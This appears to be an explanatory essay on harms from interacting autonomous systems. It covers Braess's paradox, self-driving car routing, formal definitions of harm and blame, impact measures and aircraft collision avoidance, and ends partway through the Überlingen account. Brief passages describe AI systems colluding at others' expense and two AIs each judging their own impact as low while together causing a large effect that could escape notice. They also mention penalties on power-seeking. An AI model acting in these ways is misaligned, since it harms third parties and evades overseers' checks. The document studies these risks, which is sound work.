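# Preventing Individual Harm and Collective Social Effects from Interacting Autonomous Systems

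## What the two goals are and why the first does not secure the second

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses its surroundings and acts without a person approving each action. Examples include driverless cars and the programs that trade shares, set prices in online shops and sort job applications. Most work on their safety concerns one system at a time, such as whether a car stops for a child or whether a program rejects an applicant because of her race. A second body of work, scattered across traffic engineering, economics and computer science, concerns what happens when many systems act in the same place.

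Nathan Lambert, a robotics and machine-learning researcher, stated both goals in *Towards an Ethics for Roboticists*, an essay in his newsletter, Interconnects. He wanted to design systems that "do no harm to individuals" and cause no "societal restructuring from downstream multi-system interactions". The essay is undated, but it mentions the draft of a comparative study that is probably *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021), which Lambert co-wrote.

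Lambert used pedestrians to illustrate the second goal. A single driverless car in a city is a curiosity, and people on foot keep clear of it. But if driverless cars made up, say, 10% of the cars, their collective behaviour might define what it means to be a pedestrian, because people on the pavement would no longer decide when to cross. The 10% figure is an illustration, and Lambert had no data to show that streets would change this way. In his example, walking through the city becomes a different activity even if no car ever hurts anyone.

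Individual harm is a loss that a system's action causes to an identifiable person. A collective effect is a change in traffic, a market or a society that arises from many systems together and that none of them was built to produce. A rough way to tell them apart is to imagine one system gone. Without the car that hit a cyclist, there is no injury, but removing one car from a traffic jam, or one pricing program from a market with fifty, leaves the jam or the price about where it was. Both kinds can affect the same people. A shopper who pays a little more every week has lost money, even though she can't trace the loss to any one program.

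### Which changes count

Some collective effects, such as a collapse in share prices or gridlock at a junction, happen within minutes. Others develop over years, as when prices drift upwards, drivers and pedestrians settle into new habits about who gives way, or a residential street becomes a through road. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the Fraunhofer FOKUS institute in Berlin, makes the same distinction. Its example of a sudden effect is a blackout in a power grid run by AI systems. Its example of a slow one is political polarisation, which it attributes to the interplay of media, ranking algorithms and public opinion on social networks.

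The difference matters most for measurement. An engineer can compare the hour before a blackout with the hour after. Polarisation builds up over years, with no clear start and while much else changes, so any estimate of how much the algorithms contributed depends on a guess about how opinion would have moved without them.

Darius and colleagues define systemic risk, in systems that combine people and technology, as the risk of events that significantly impair the whole system or a large part of it, or that may seriously damage social values, assets or goods. They plainly mean to include slow erosion, though "event" is an awkward word for it. Their definition is usefully narrower than Lambert's second goal because it requires damage, not just change. They add that a system does not always behave well when its components do, so an assessor has to judge the whole system against its purpose.

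Taken literally, Lambert's wording would rule out almost any technology worth having. Lifts changed the height of cities, and telephones changed who could do business with whom. Lambert noted that the fleet-wide effect he met most often in discussions of driverless cars was smoother traffic, which is also a restructuring, but one most people would accept. The second goal should therefore be to prevent only changes that are both unchosen and unwanted. A change is unchosen if nobody with the authority to decide for the people affected, such as a city council or a legislature, decided on it. It is unwanted if the people affected would rather go back, if they knew what going back involved.

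*D3C* (2020), a paper on learning agents, gives the example of New York closing Broadway near Times Square. The closure changed the use of the street as thoroughly as any fleet of cars could, but it fails the first condition because the mayor ordered it in 2009 to relieve congestion, and voters knew whom to blame if it went badly. The second condition is harder to apply because people get used to what is around them, and most changes help some people and hurt others.

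### How interactions multiply

Testing systems one at a time leaves out their interactions, which soon outnumber the systems. Each of *n* systems can affect *n* − 1 others, which gives *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs. The order matters because two systems may not affect each other equally. For example, a braking car affects the car behind it far more than the one in front. Five systems make 20 pairs and 100 make 9,900. Lambert's Interconnects essay gives the same figures but calls the growth exponential. It is quadratic, meaning that doubling the number of systems roughly quadruples the number of pairs. The number of possible groups of any size does grow exponentially, and 100 systems have 2¹⁰⁰ possible subsets, a number with 31 digits. Even if a tester considers only pairs, a town with 4,000 cars has almost 16 million of them.

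Most of those pairs hardly matter, because a car on one side of town has almost no effect on a car on the other. The number of pairs is an upper limit on how many pairwise effects there are to check, and a poor measure of danger. It also leaves out cumulative effects. Cars sharing a road each add a little to the congestion they all face, and the total can lead to trouble that no particular pair causes.

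### Braess's paradox and the price of anarchy

The clearest demonstration comes from Dietrich Braess, a German mathematician, who showed in 1968 that a new road can make every driver's journey longer without any accident or fault. Tittel's *Braess's Paradox as a Routing Problem* works through the usual teaching example.

Every morning 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End by one of two routes, through A or through B. Each route consists of a narrow road and a wide one. A narrow road takes *T*/100 minutes when *T* cars use it, while a wide road takes 45 minutes however many cars use it. The narrow road comes first on the route through A and last on the route through B.

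The drivers split evenly, with 2,000 cars on each narrow road, so both routes take 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes. A driver who switches routes adds a car to the other narrow road and takes 2,001/100 + 45 = 65.01 minutes, so nobody has a reason to switch. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no one can do better by changing only their own choice.

Now the city opens a shortcut from A to B that takes no time to drive. The first driver to try it takes the narrow road to A, crosses to B and takes the other narrow road to End. That journey lasts 2,000/100 + 0 + 2,001/100 = 40.01 minutes, a saving of almost 25. The others follow, because the new route is faster than either old one whatever other drivers do. A narrow road takes at most 40 minutes, even with all 4,000 cars on it, while a wide road always takes 45. When all 4,000 drivers use the shortcut, each journey takes 40 +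 0 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who returned to an old route would need 40 + 45 = 85, so no one switches back, even though every journey now takes 15 minutes longer than before the shortcut opened.

An inspector who tested each of these 4,000 cars alone, to see whether its navigation software found the fastest legal route, would pass them all. According to Tittel, real navigation services also find the best route for each user separately, even though they pool position data from all their users.

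The price of anarchy puts a number on the loss. It is the total cost when everyone chooses selfishly, divided by the lowest total cost that a planner could achieve on the same network. The lowest cost takes some working out here, because a planner would make a little use of the shortcut. Suppose *x* drivers take it and the rest split evenly between the old routes. Each narrow road then carries 2,000 + *x*/2 cars, and the total travel time in minutes is

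2(2,000 + *x*/2)²/100 + 45(4,000 − *x*).

This is smallest at *x* = 500, where the average journey takes 64.7 minutes. The price of anarchy is therefore 80/64.7, or about 1.24.

| State of the network | Drivers on the shortcut | Their journey (minutes) | Everyone else's journey (minutes) | Average (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shortcut | none | – | 65 | 65 |
| Shortcut open, each driver picks the fastest route | 4,000 | 80 | – | 80 |
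| Shortcut open, planner minimises the average | 500 | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 |

In the last row, reaching the best average requires 3,500 people to drive two and a half minutes longer than they did before the shortcut existed, so that 500 can save twenty minutes. The two goals can conflict even in a toy network.

Learning software reaches the same kind of inefficient outcome as the reasoning drivers. In *D3C*, agents that gradually adjusted their routes to cut their own costs settled at a total cost 80/65 times the lowest achievable on a network of this kind, while agents that could compromise came close to the lowest. This ratio, the price of anarchy, cannot exceed 4/3 when delay rises linearly with traffic, and some networks reach that limit. In one such network, from *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026), a new link raises the total cost at equilibrium from 300 to 400,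 although the lowest achievable cost stays at 300.

It is much less certain how often real roads behave like this. *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (Youn, Gastner and Jeong, 2007) modelled parts of three cities and found seven roads in London and twelve in New York whose closure would shorten journeys. Those figures hold for one pair of endpoints in each city at one volume of traffic, and the paper warns that the roads would differ for other journeys. When New York closed 42nd Street for Earth Day in 1990, traffic seemed to flow better than usual, but this was a single holiday and some people may have left their cars at home. New capacity often does help. In a simplified model of the Amsterdam metro from the 2026 study of congestion games, two successive extensions cut the total cost from 9,700 to 7,349 and then to 6,648, with a price of anarchy of exactly 1 throughout. The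 paradox proves that individually sensible choices can leave everyone worse off, but it gives no reason to expect that they usually do.

Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test, with much smaller losses, in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*. They let simulated commuters settle into regular routes on the street network of Ingolstadt, Germany. Then they turned 40% of the vehicles into self-driving cars, each of which learned over many simulated days to minimise its own travel time. Journeys in the other vehicles took 1.7% longer, or about twenty seconds on a twenty-minute trip, which is too little for any driver to notice or sue over.

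The researchers then trained the software to maximise a new reward, −*e* − *βm*, where *e* is the car's own travel time, *m* is the delay it causes everyone else, and *β* sets how much that delay counts. They calculated *m* by rerunning the same day without the car and adding up the differences in travel time for all the other vehicles. The increase for other vehicles fell to 1.1%, and the self-driving cars' trips also became faster. A larger *β* could help human drivers further, but it slowed the self-driving cars and traffic overall.

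The method takes a lot of computation because each car needs its own rerun for each day. Training 400 cars over 10,000 days would take four million extra simulations. Psarou and colleagues got similar results by computing *m* only for the cars whose choices mattered most. One weakness of the study is that the simulated humans stopped learning once the self-driving cars arrived. Real commuters would look for new routes, so the 1.7% might shrink or grow.

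### Kinds of failure, and where to put the remedy

Congestion is only one way for systems to go wrong together. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort the failures into three types by asking what the systems are after and whether anyone wants them to cooperate:

- Miscoordination: systems with the same goal fail to fit their actions together.
- Conflict: systems with different but overlapping goals end up in a state that some could improve on at no cost to the rest.
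- Collusion: systems that ought to compete cooperate instead, at someone else's expense.

"Conflict" has a broader meaning here than in ordinary speech. The 80-minute commute counts as a conflict because all 4,000 drivers would prefer the 65-minute one, even though they aren't fighting each other.

Hammond and colleagues studied miscoordination in a small experiment with language models that drove simulated cars. They trained one model on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an ambulance, and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Together the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The models were versions of GPT-3.5, now long out of date, and forty runs is a small sample. Still, the models lacked a common rule even though each had learned a good one. Hammond and colleagues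 expect miscoordination to fade as systems get better at communicating, except where there is no time to communicate. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, where the systems' own goals differ from the outcome that people want, so more capable systems may make matters worse.

The same reasoning applies to AI agents, which are autonomous systems that use language models and software tools to carry out tasks. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". They were writing about agents that all belong to one organisation, which is the easier case because the organisation can reconfigure any of them.

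How to fix this depends on where a remedy can be applied. A per-system rule is one that an inspector can check on a single system, such as "stop at red lights" or "find the fastest legal route". An environment-level control is a rule or device in the shared road, market or network. Closing the shortcut is such a control, and it returns the commute to 65 minutes. A toll could do slightly better. If all drivers value their time equally, a charge worth 22.5 minutes would lead exactly 500 of them to use the shortcut. If the city then divided the revenue equally among all drivers, each would have the equivalent of a 64.7-minute commute.

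The line between the two is somewhat blurred. "Never use the shortcut" is a per-system rule that works, but nobody would think to write it without first studying the whole network. The reward in the Ingolstadt simulations is also a mixed case, because it is built into each car but calculating it requires information from beyond that car.

The two goals also differ in who can act on them. A carmaker can rewrite its own software but cannot levy a toll. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, makes the same point about AI agents. As one organisation's agents begin to deal with other organisations' agents, the available controls shift from those the organisation can apply itself to shared rules and public infrastructure.

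Three questions therefore arise wherever autonomous systems interact, whether in the air, on a stock exchange or in a hiring department. One is specification, or what the systems should achieve or avoid. Two goals can be easy to write down and still conflict. In Braess's network, 500 cars must take the shortcut to keep the average journey short, but no car can take it if nobody is to be slower than before.

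Another difficulty is measurement, which requires a baseline to compare the outcome with. The 1.7% in Ingolstadt is relative to traffic before self-driving cars arrived, whereas the delay in the cars' reward is relative to traffic on the same day with one fewer car. Choosing a baseline is no easier when judging whether a machine has harmed one person.

The last is practice, where somebody has to turn the goal and the number into a device, a law or a routine. This could be as modest as a Reward Report, a regularly updated public record of what a learning system optimises and how it behaves after release. This step can fail even when the right measure is known, because a traffic engineer, for example, may know exactly which road to close but lack the authority to close it.

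## Defining harm so that a machine can avoid it

An action harms a person if she would have been better off without it, according to what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account. If a patient dies after taking a drug, for example, the drug harmed her only if she would have lived without it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turns this account into a formula that a program can use to choose between actions.

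They compare an action *a* with a default action *ā*, such as giving no treatment. If *x* describes the circumstances and *y* is the outcome, the harm is

*h*(*a*, *x*, *y*) = Σ P(*y*′ | *a*, *x*, *y*) · max{0, *U*(*ā*, *x*, *y*′) − *U*(*a*, *x*, *y*)}.

The sum runs over every outcome *y*′ that the default could have produced. *U* measures how well off the person is, and P is the probability that the default would have led to *y*′, given what actually happened. Because of the maximum with zero, outcomes in which she would have been worse off don't offset those in which she would have been better off. Before acting, the machine picks the action with the highest expected value of *U* − *λh*, where the weight *λ* is its harm aversion. At *λ* = 0, it maximises only the person's expected welfare.

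An example with two imaginary drugs shows what the extra term does. Half the patients with a disease recover untreated. Drug A cures 60% of the other half and harms nobody. Drug B cures 80% of the other half but kills 20% of those who would have recovered untreated.

| Per 100 patients | Survivors among the 50 who would recover untreated | Survivors among the 50 who would die untreated | All survivors | Harmed |
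|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Drug A | 50 | 30 | 80 | 0 |
| Drug B | 40 | 40 | 80 | 10 |

A trial that counted survivors would rate the drugs equal. But with no treatment as the default, drug B harms 10% of patients and drug A harms none. Another 10% die after taking B but would have died anyway. The penalised score is 80 for A and 80 − 10*λ* for B, so A scores higher for any positive *λ*. Richens and colleagues believe doctors would also favour A.

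Harm aversion differs from ordinary caution. In another example, an AI assistant manages an $80 investment with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. It can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it, or make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain. A program that penalises variance never makes the trade, however large the penalty, because shrinking the investment reduces the variance and the trade does not. A program that penalises harm makes the trade if the penalty's weight, *λ*, is above about 12. If someone sets *λ* lower, the program multiplies the investment by 20, which could turn a loss of $100 into one of $2,000.

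### Why outcome data are not enough

Most machine-learning systems pursue what Richens and colleagues call factual objectives, which depend only on what the system did and what happened next. They proved that every such objective can fail if a person's welfare depends at least partly on outcomes and the machine can choose between a default action and two others. For each objective, there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes after which a needlessly harmful action scores best or ties for best, and retraining the machine after the change does not help. An action is needlessly harmful if another action would do less harm and be at least as good for the person on average.

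The proof uses pairs of worlds that look identical in the data. Suppose 50% of patients survive without treatment and 80% survive with drug B, which kills the other 20%. If everyone B kills would have died anyway, B harms nobody. If they would all have recovered without it, B harms 20% of patients. No trial can distinguish these two worlds, because nobody can both take a drug and not take it. A factual objective ranks the choices the same way in both worlds, even when the less harmful choice differs.

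The theorem shows that such a change exists, but not that it is likely. The remedy is also hard to apply, because the machine needs a causal model of how each person's outcome comes about. Without one, Richens and colleagues suggest assuming the greatest harm consistent with the data. For both drugs this maximum is 20%, the share of patients who die, so a machine with only survival rates still couldn't distinguish A from B.

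They tried the full method on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, using a dose-response model fitted to randomised trials. The dose with the greatest average effect on symptoms was 19.3 mg a day. With *λ* = 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Giving up 0.2% of the average benefit halved the expected harm, and giving up 2% cut it by 90%. A patient counts as harmed here if their symptoms end up worse than they would have been without the drug, so side effects don't count. The calculation also assumes that the same chance factors would affect a patient at every dose, which cannot be confirmed from the trial data.

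### A rival account

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, argue that an action can harm people who would have been no better off without it. In one of their cases, a military drone has to choose whether to bomb a camp that may belong to rebels or to refugees. It bombs the camp and kills the refugees, whom the rebels were about to kill anyway. If harm is measured by comparing this outcome with what would have happened had the drone done nothing, the harm is zero. Philosophers call such cases pre-emption, because one cause acts before another can.

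Their definition has two main conditions. The person must end up below a default level of welfare, and the action, rather than some alternative, must have caused a worse outcome instead of a better one. To test for causation, they change the action while holding some other facts as they actually were. The rebels did not kill the refugees. If that fact stays fixed and the bomb is removed, the refugees live, so the bomb harmed them.

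Richens and colleagues reach the same conclusion by leaving out any effect that occurs through the rebels' behaviour. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller too much freedom to choose which effects to leave out. Richens and colleagues reply that this choice is part of the question. A thief who steals $1 from Bob, and so prevents another thief from stealing $2, seems to harm Bob. Someone who shoots a captive to spare him death by torture arguably does not harm the captive, although the two cases have the same causal structure.

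They also offer a counterexample to the causal account. An officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy marksman shoots the soldier dead. If the officer had attempted the rescue, a second marksman would have shot the soldier instead. If we hold fixed the fact that the second marksman did not fire, the rescue succeeds, so the causal account implies that the officer harmed the soldier, even though no rescue could have worked.

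The other dispute is about the default. If the default is no treatment, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) consider this unacceptable in *Quantifying Harm*, and instead take being cured as the default and compare each drug with every alternative. Drug B then harms the 20% of its patients who die, because it kills them before the disease can. Drug A harms 16%, since 20% of its patients die and B would have saved four-fifths of them. Richens and colleagues answer that doctors would normally call A less effective for those patients rather than harmful.

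The default matters for driverless cars too. Beckers and colleagues imagine a car that will hit a stationary vehicle in 8 seconds. Its driver, Bob, is supposed to get 10 seconds to take control, so the car steers into a safety fence without alerting him. Bob is hurt, but much less badly than if the car had done nothing. If the default is doing nothing, the car did not harm him. On the causal account it did, although the manufacturer can argue that the alternative was worse. Bob says he could have avoided both collisions if the car had alerted him. Neither definition settles whether a warning belongs among the options, so someone has to decide.

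The causal account is also harder to compute, because the number of combinations to check can grow exponentially with the number of variables, though Beckers and colleagues expect most practical models to be small. Engineers can avoid both the computation and the dispute by using a narrow rule, such as a safe following distance. For more general systems, *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) applies these ideas to an AI's internal model of the world, to measure a decision's expected harm according to that model.

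### When no single machine makes a difference

How bad it is to harm many people can depend on who they are as well as how much each is harmed. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues point out that a policy that harms 1,000 people out of 100,000 seems worse if all the victims belong to one poor minority than if they are selected at random. They propose a penalty whenever the average harm to a specified group exceeds the population average by a set margin.

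They also adjust small probabilities to reflect how people treat small risks. In their example, a trip at the speed limit carries a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal crash, and driving at 80% of the limit halves that risk. Most people ignore the difference, so the adjustment can set the difference to zero. That may be reasonable for one driver, but for a fleet making ten million trips a day, it would leave out five deaths a day.

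A worse problem arises when each machine's effect really is zero. Suppose a road jams whenever it has at least 1,000 cars, and a jam delays every car by ten minutes. If 1,200 cars are on the road, the drivers lose 200 hours in total. Removing any one car leaves 1,199, so the jam remains. Each car's counterfactual harm is therefore zero, and so is the sum across all cars. The jam is overdetermined, meaning it has more than enough causes. Cars with accurate traffic data that maximised *U* − *λh* would drive into it however large *λ* was.

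Under the causal account, no single car caused the harm either, because removing one still leaves 1,199. But a set of actions can also count as a cause. The actions of any 201 cars form such a set, since removing those cars would leave only 999. Every car therefore belongs to a vast number of sets that caused the harm.

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern proposed grading responsibility instead of treating it as all or nothing. A voter's degree of responsibility for an election result is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the number of other votes that would have to change before hers became decisive. Each voter in an 11–0 result therefore has a degree of 1/6 (*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, 2014). In the jam, 200 other cars would have to leave before one car's choice mattered, so each car has a degree of 1/201. The degrees of all 1,200 cars add up to almost 6, so they are not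 shares of a total.

### Judging the group and dividing the harm

Another approach starts with the group's blame. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes 100 fishermen on a lake whose fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each expects ten others to overfish, does so too, and is almost blameless by the usual individual test. Friedenberg and Halpern instead ask how much less likely the collapse would have been if the fishermen had coordinated, and how hard it would have been to coordinate. The group deserves little blame if the fishermen had no common language, but a lot if they could easily have agreed on quotas. By that reasoning, companies whose cars can exchange data by radio would bear more blame for a traffic jam than companies whose cars cannot.

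The result depends on how the cars are grouped. If one company runs 300 of the 1,200 cars, removing its fleet leaves 900 and ends the delay, so the fleet delayed the other 900 drivers by ten minutes each. If the company splits into three firms with 100 cars each, removing any one firm's cars leaves 1,100 and the same delay, so each firm's harm is zero.

*HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating incidents among AI agents, uses the term "laundering" for a similar trick, in which someone spreads a harmful act over redundant agents so that no single agent is necessary. To counter this, it proposes a score that compares the harm prevented by removing the whole set of agents with the harm prevented by removing one agent at a time. A score near 1, as in the jam, means that the combination produced the harm, but it does not show how to divide the blame among the agents.

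Friedenberg and Halpern calculate each member's share of a group's harm with the Shapley value, a method from game theory. The method adds members to the group one by one and measures how much each increases the harm on joining. A member's share is its average increase over every possible joining order. In the jam, whichever car joins thousandth adds the most harm. Every car is equally likely to be thousandth, so each gets an equal share of the 12,000 minutes, which is ten minutes.

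*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) gives an example in which two agents have unequal shares of responsibility. Two driverless cars approach a slippery junction, neither brakes, and they crash. Car 1 would have had a 20% chance of failing to stop if it had braked, and car 2 a 60% chance. The cars crash only if both fail to stop, so the chance of a crash is 12% if both brake, 60% if only car 2 does, 20% if only car 1 does, and 100% if neither does.

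Car 1's failure to brake adds 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48 to the risk if car 2 brakes, and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 if it does not. The average is 0.64. For car 2, the same calculation gives 0.08 and 0.4, which average 0.24. The shares add up to 0.88, and the remaining 0.12 is unavoidable risk.

Car 1 bears more responsibility because it was better able to stop. That fits the idea that people should answer for what they could have prevented, but it gives manufacturers an incentive to fit worse brakes, which would reduce their cars' share of responsibility. To remove that incentive, the calculation would have to treat the choice of brakes as an action too. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) raises a related objection, that Shapley shares can put more blame on whoever contributes more to a joint task.

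Dividing harm among machines can also help to train them. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) deals with robots, such as warehouse robots, that cause little or no damage alone but cause damage together. The robots receive a joint penalty, which a program then splits into individual penalties based on what would have happened if each robot had acted differently.

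### The debate from Parfit to Kagan

Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, rejected the view, implied by the equal Shapley shares in the jam, that each participant is responsible for a fixed share of the total. He held that people should ask what difference an act makes. But he thought an act can also be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if its own effect is imperceptible or the harm is overdetermined.

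In a case of Derek Parfit's that McMahan (2021) discusses, a thousand torturers each press a button that gives each of a thousand victims a shock too weak to feel. Together the shocks cause great suffering. Parfit concluded that if no torturer's own effect explains the wrong, "we must appeal to what the torturers together do". McMahan told the New Statesman that this solution was "not uncontentious". Parfit's solution seems to treat a torturer who causes one person agony as no worse than one whose effect nobody can detect.

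*Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) defends the simpler answer that an act which seems to make no difference might still make one, and that this chance counts. Suppose a driver thinks that the number of other cars on the road is equally likely to be anything from 900 to 1,299. There is a 1-in-400 chance that it is 999 and that her car will cause the jam. The jam would delay the others by almost 10,000 minutes in total, so her expected harm to them is about 25 minutes of delay.

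This reasoning partly rescues Richens and colleagues' formula, because a machine that is unsure about the traffic averages over the possibilities before it acts. But if live data show 1,200 cars on the road, the uncertainty disappears and the expected harm returns to zero, so the car drives less carefully when it has better information.

In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) rejects the appeal to expected consequences. *What Is the Point of Helping?* calls Kagan's approach untenable. *Inefficacy, pre-emption and structural injustice* argues that an act may make no difference even if every effect counts, however tiny. If a road is popular, for example, a driver who stays at home may just make room for someone else.

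The objection that one act changes nothing is much weaker for a manufacturer than for a driver, because one software decision can change the behaviour of a whole fleet. If the fleet is large enough, that decision alone determines whether the road jams.

### Penalising change instead of harm

The definitions so far require a measure of how well off people are. Impact measures, which AI safety researchers developed for machines with incomplete instructions, avoid this need by penalising a machine for changing its surroundings. The penalty applies to good changes as well as bad ones, so someone still has to decide which social changes are unwanted.

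*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) proposes a measure of lost options called relative reachability. For every possible state, it compares how easily the machine can reach that state from its current state with how easily it could have done so from a baseline state. The penalty is the average reduction across all states. Moving a vase incurs a small penalty because the machine can put it back, but breaking it incurs a larger one because the machine can no longer reach any state in which the vase is intact.

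Attainable utility preservation, from *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), looks at the machine's ability to pursue other goals. The penalty for action *a* in state *s* is

Σ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)|,

where *Qᵢ* is the most that the machine could go on to achieve on auxiliary goal *i*, and ∅ means doing nothing. The machine maximises its ordinary reward minus a weighted and scaled version of this sum. Gains in ability count as well as losses, which discourages it from acquiring power that its task does not need. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the method produced careful and effective behaviour even with randomly generated auxiliary goals. Those tests took place in small grid worlds, far simpler than a street. The idea is still in use, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) draws on it in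 work on supervising AI systems.

Both measures need a baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) compares three baselines. Each one fails in the traffic jam when a single car uses it to decide whether to join 1,199 other cars.

| Baseline | Comparison | Weakness even with one machine | Effect in the jam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world before the machine began | Penalises changes that the machine did not cause | Same penalty whether the car drives or stays at home |
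| Inaction | The world if the machine had never acted | Can reward undoing a useful result | No penalty for the jam |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the machine does nothing at this step | Ignores damage that doing nothing would also cause | No penalty for the jam |

The starting-state baseline could even make matters worse, because a car could reduce its penalty by keeping other drivers off the road.

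The stepwise baseline has another problem when many machines act, because each step starts from a world that the others have just changed. Suppose 50 navigation programs take turns, and each increases the traffic on a side street by 0.1% a day. The traffic doubles in two weeks, although no program makes a change larger than 0.1% in any step.

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) shows that two systems can each have a low impact by their own measure and a large one together. One AI calculates the horizontal aim of a laser that could deflect an asteroid, and another calculates the vertical aim. Each assesses its impact assuming the other is switched off, in which case the laser misses. Together they hit the asteroid. The designers want this large effect, but an unwanted one could escape notice in the same way. This method fails if the AIs are robots that can observe each other at work.

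"Doing nothing" is a poor baseline for some machines. A car that does nothing on a bend will crash, and almost any other damage looks minor compared with a crash. The 2018 paper on relative reachability suggests a default such as following the road, but notes that a default suited to every task is hard to define.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) attributes another option to Kosoy, which is to compare the machine with one that always hands decisions to a human. If only one car in the jam is replaced this way, the jam remains, because the other 1,199 cars are still there. Applying the comparison to the whole fleet requires estimating whether 1,200 human drivers would also have jammed the road, which no car can work out from its own journey.

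## Aircraft collision avoidance: coordinating two machines at a time

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which detects nearby aircraft and, if one gets too close, instructs the pilots to climb or descend. US airlines put TCAS into full-time service in 1990, making it one of the oldest cases of machines that must coordinate to keep people safe. Pilots usually fly the manoeuvre themselves, so TCAS is not fully autonomous, but they have about five seconds to respond and no time to consult the other aircraft's crew.

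The goal is much narrower than preventing harm under the general definitions. Engineers try to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They don't have to work out how well off the passengers would otherwise have been.

A booklet from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, traces the project to 1956, when two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon. The first designs proved impractical, partly because they did not let aircraft communicate, and two pilots who dodge independently can steer into each other. Designs from the late 1960s raised too many false alarms around busy airports and worked only if both aircraft carried the same equipment. TCAS instead uses transponders, the radios that most aircraft already carried to answer ground radar.

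### How TCAS II works

TCAS II, the version on large airliners, sends out a signal about once a second, and nearby transponders reply. The delay before each reply gives the distance to the other aircraft, and most replies also contain its altitude. TCAS cannot detect aircraft that lack a working transponder.

TCAS uses successive replies to calculate the closing speed, then estimates the time until the two aircraft are closest by dividing the distance between them by that speed. Two aircraft 3 nautical miles apart and closing at 480 knots have 22.5 seconds (3/480 × 3,600). At 120 knots they would have 90 seconds, which is why TCAS relies mainly on time rather than distance. It calculates the time until they reach the same altitude in a similar way.

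Between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, TCAS issues a warning, called a traffic advisory, when both times are below 40 seconds. It issues an instruction, called a resolution advisory, when both are below 25 seconds. The thresholds are longer at high altitude and shorter near the ground, because longer thresholds give more protection but more needless alerts. Time thresholds alone would miss some dangers. Two aircraft half a mile apart and closing at 20 knots have 90 seconds left, but a small turn could bring them together much sooner. TCAS therefore also applies minimum distances, whatever the closing speed.

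To choose an instruction, TCAS projects the other aircraft's path and compares the effects of its own pilot climbing or descending. It normally picks the direction that leaves the larger vertical gap, but it avoids sending one aircraft through the other's altitude if it can achieve enough separation without doing so. It then selects the gentlest manoeuvre that provides that separation.

The two aircraft must also move in opposite directions. If one TCAS chooses "climb" first, it sends a message that limits the other to descending. Occasionally both choose the same direction at the same moment, and the aircraft with the higher transponder address then reverses its choice. The address is an identification number, so the rule is arbitrary, but it works because every unit follows it. The language models that blocked an ambulance in Hammond and colleagues' experiment had no such shared rule.

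TCAS units can also collectively interfere with ground radar, which shares their radio frequencies. Each unit's signals briefly keep nearby transponders from answering anyone else, so too many units could prevent controllers' radar from detecting aircraft. Every unit therefore broadcasts its presence every 8 to 10 seconds, counts the others within about 30 nautical miles, and transmits less often and at lower power as the number grows. This rule is meant to keep TCAS from blocking any transponder more than 2% of the time. Engineers had to base the rule on the capacity of the whole channel, although an inspector can test whether a single unit follows it.

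Predictions of how TCAS would affect other traffic were less successful. Before it entered service, the FAA's analysis of radar data suggested that 90% of instructions would require an altitude change of less than 300 feet, so an aircraft avoiding one neighbour would be unlikely to disturb another. In service, pilots often moved much further than that, which disrupted the controllers' work. Version 7.0, which airlines began installing in 1999, was designed to reduce the number of instructions and the size of the deviations.

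### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 airliner approached each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Both had working TCAS units. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the last minute before they collided.

| Seconds before the collision | Boeing | Tupolev |
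|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | – | Controller begins an instruction to descend |
| 36 | TCAS: "descend"; the captain starts to comply two seconds later | TCAS: "climb"; the pilot is already starting to descend |
| 29 | Descending | Controller repeats the instruction to descend, and the crew acknowledges it |
| 22 | TCAS: "increase descent" | Descending |
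| 13 | Crew reports a TCAS descent, but the controller does not hear | Descending |
| 8 | Descending | TCAS: "increase climb"; the descent continues |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The Tupolev's copilot had pointed out the instruction to climb, but the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down.

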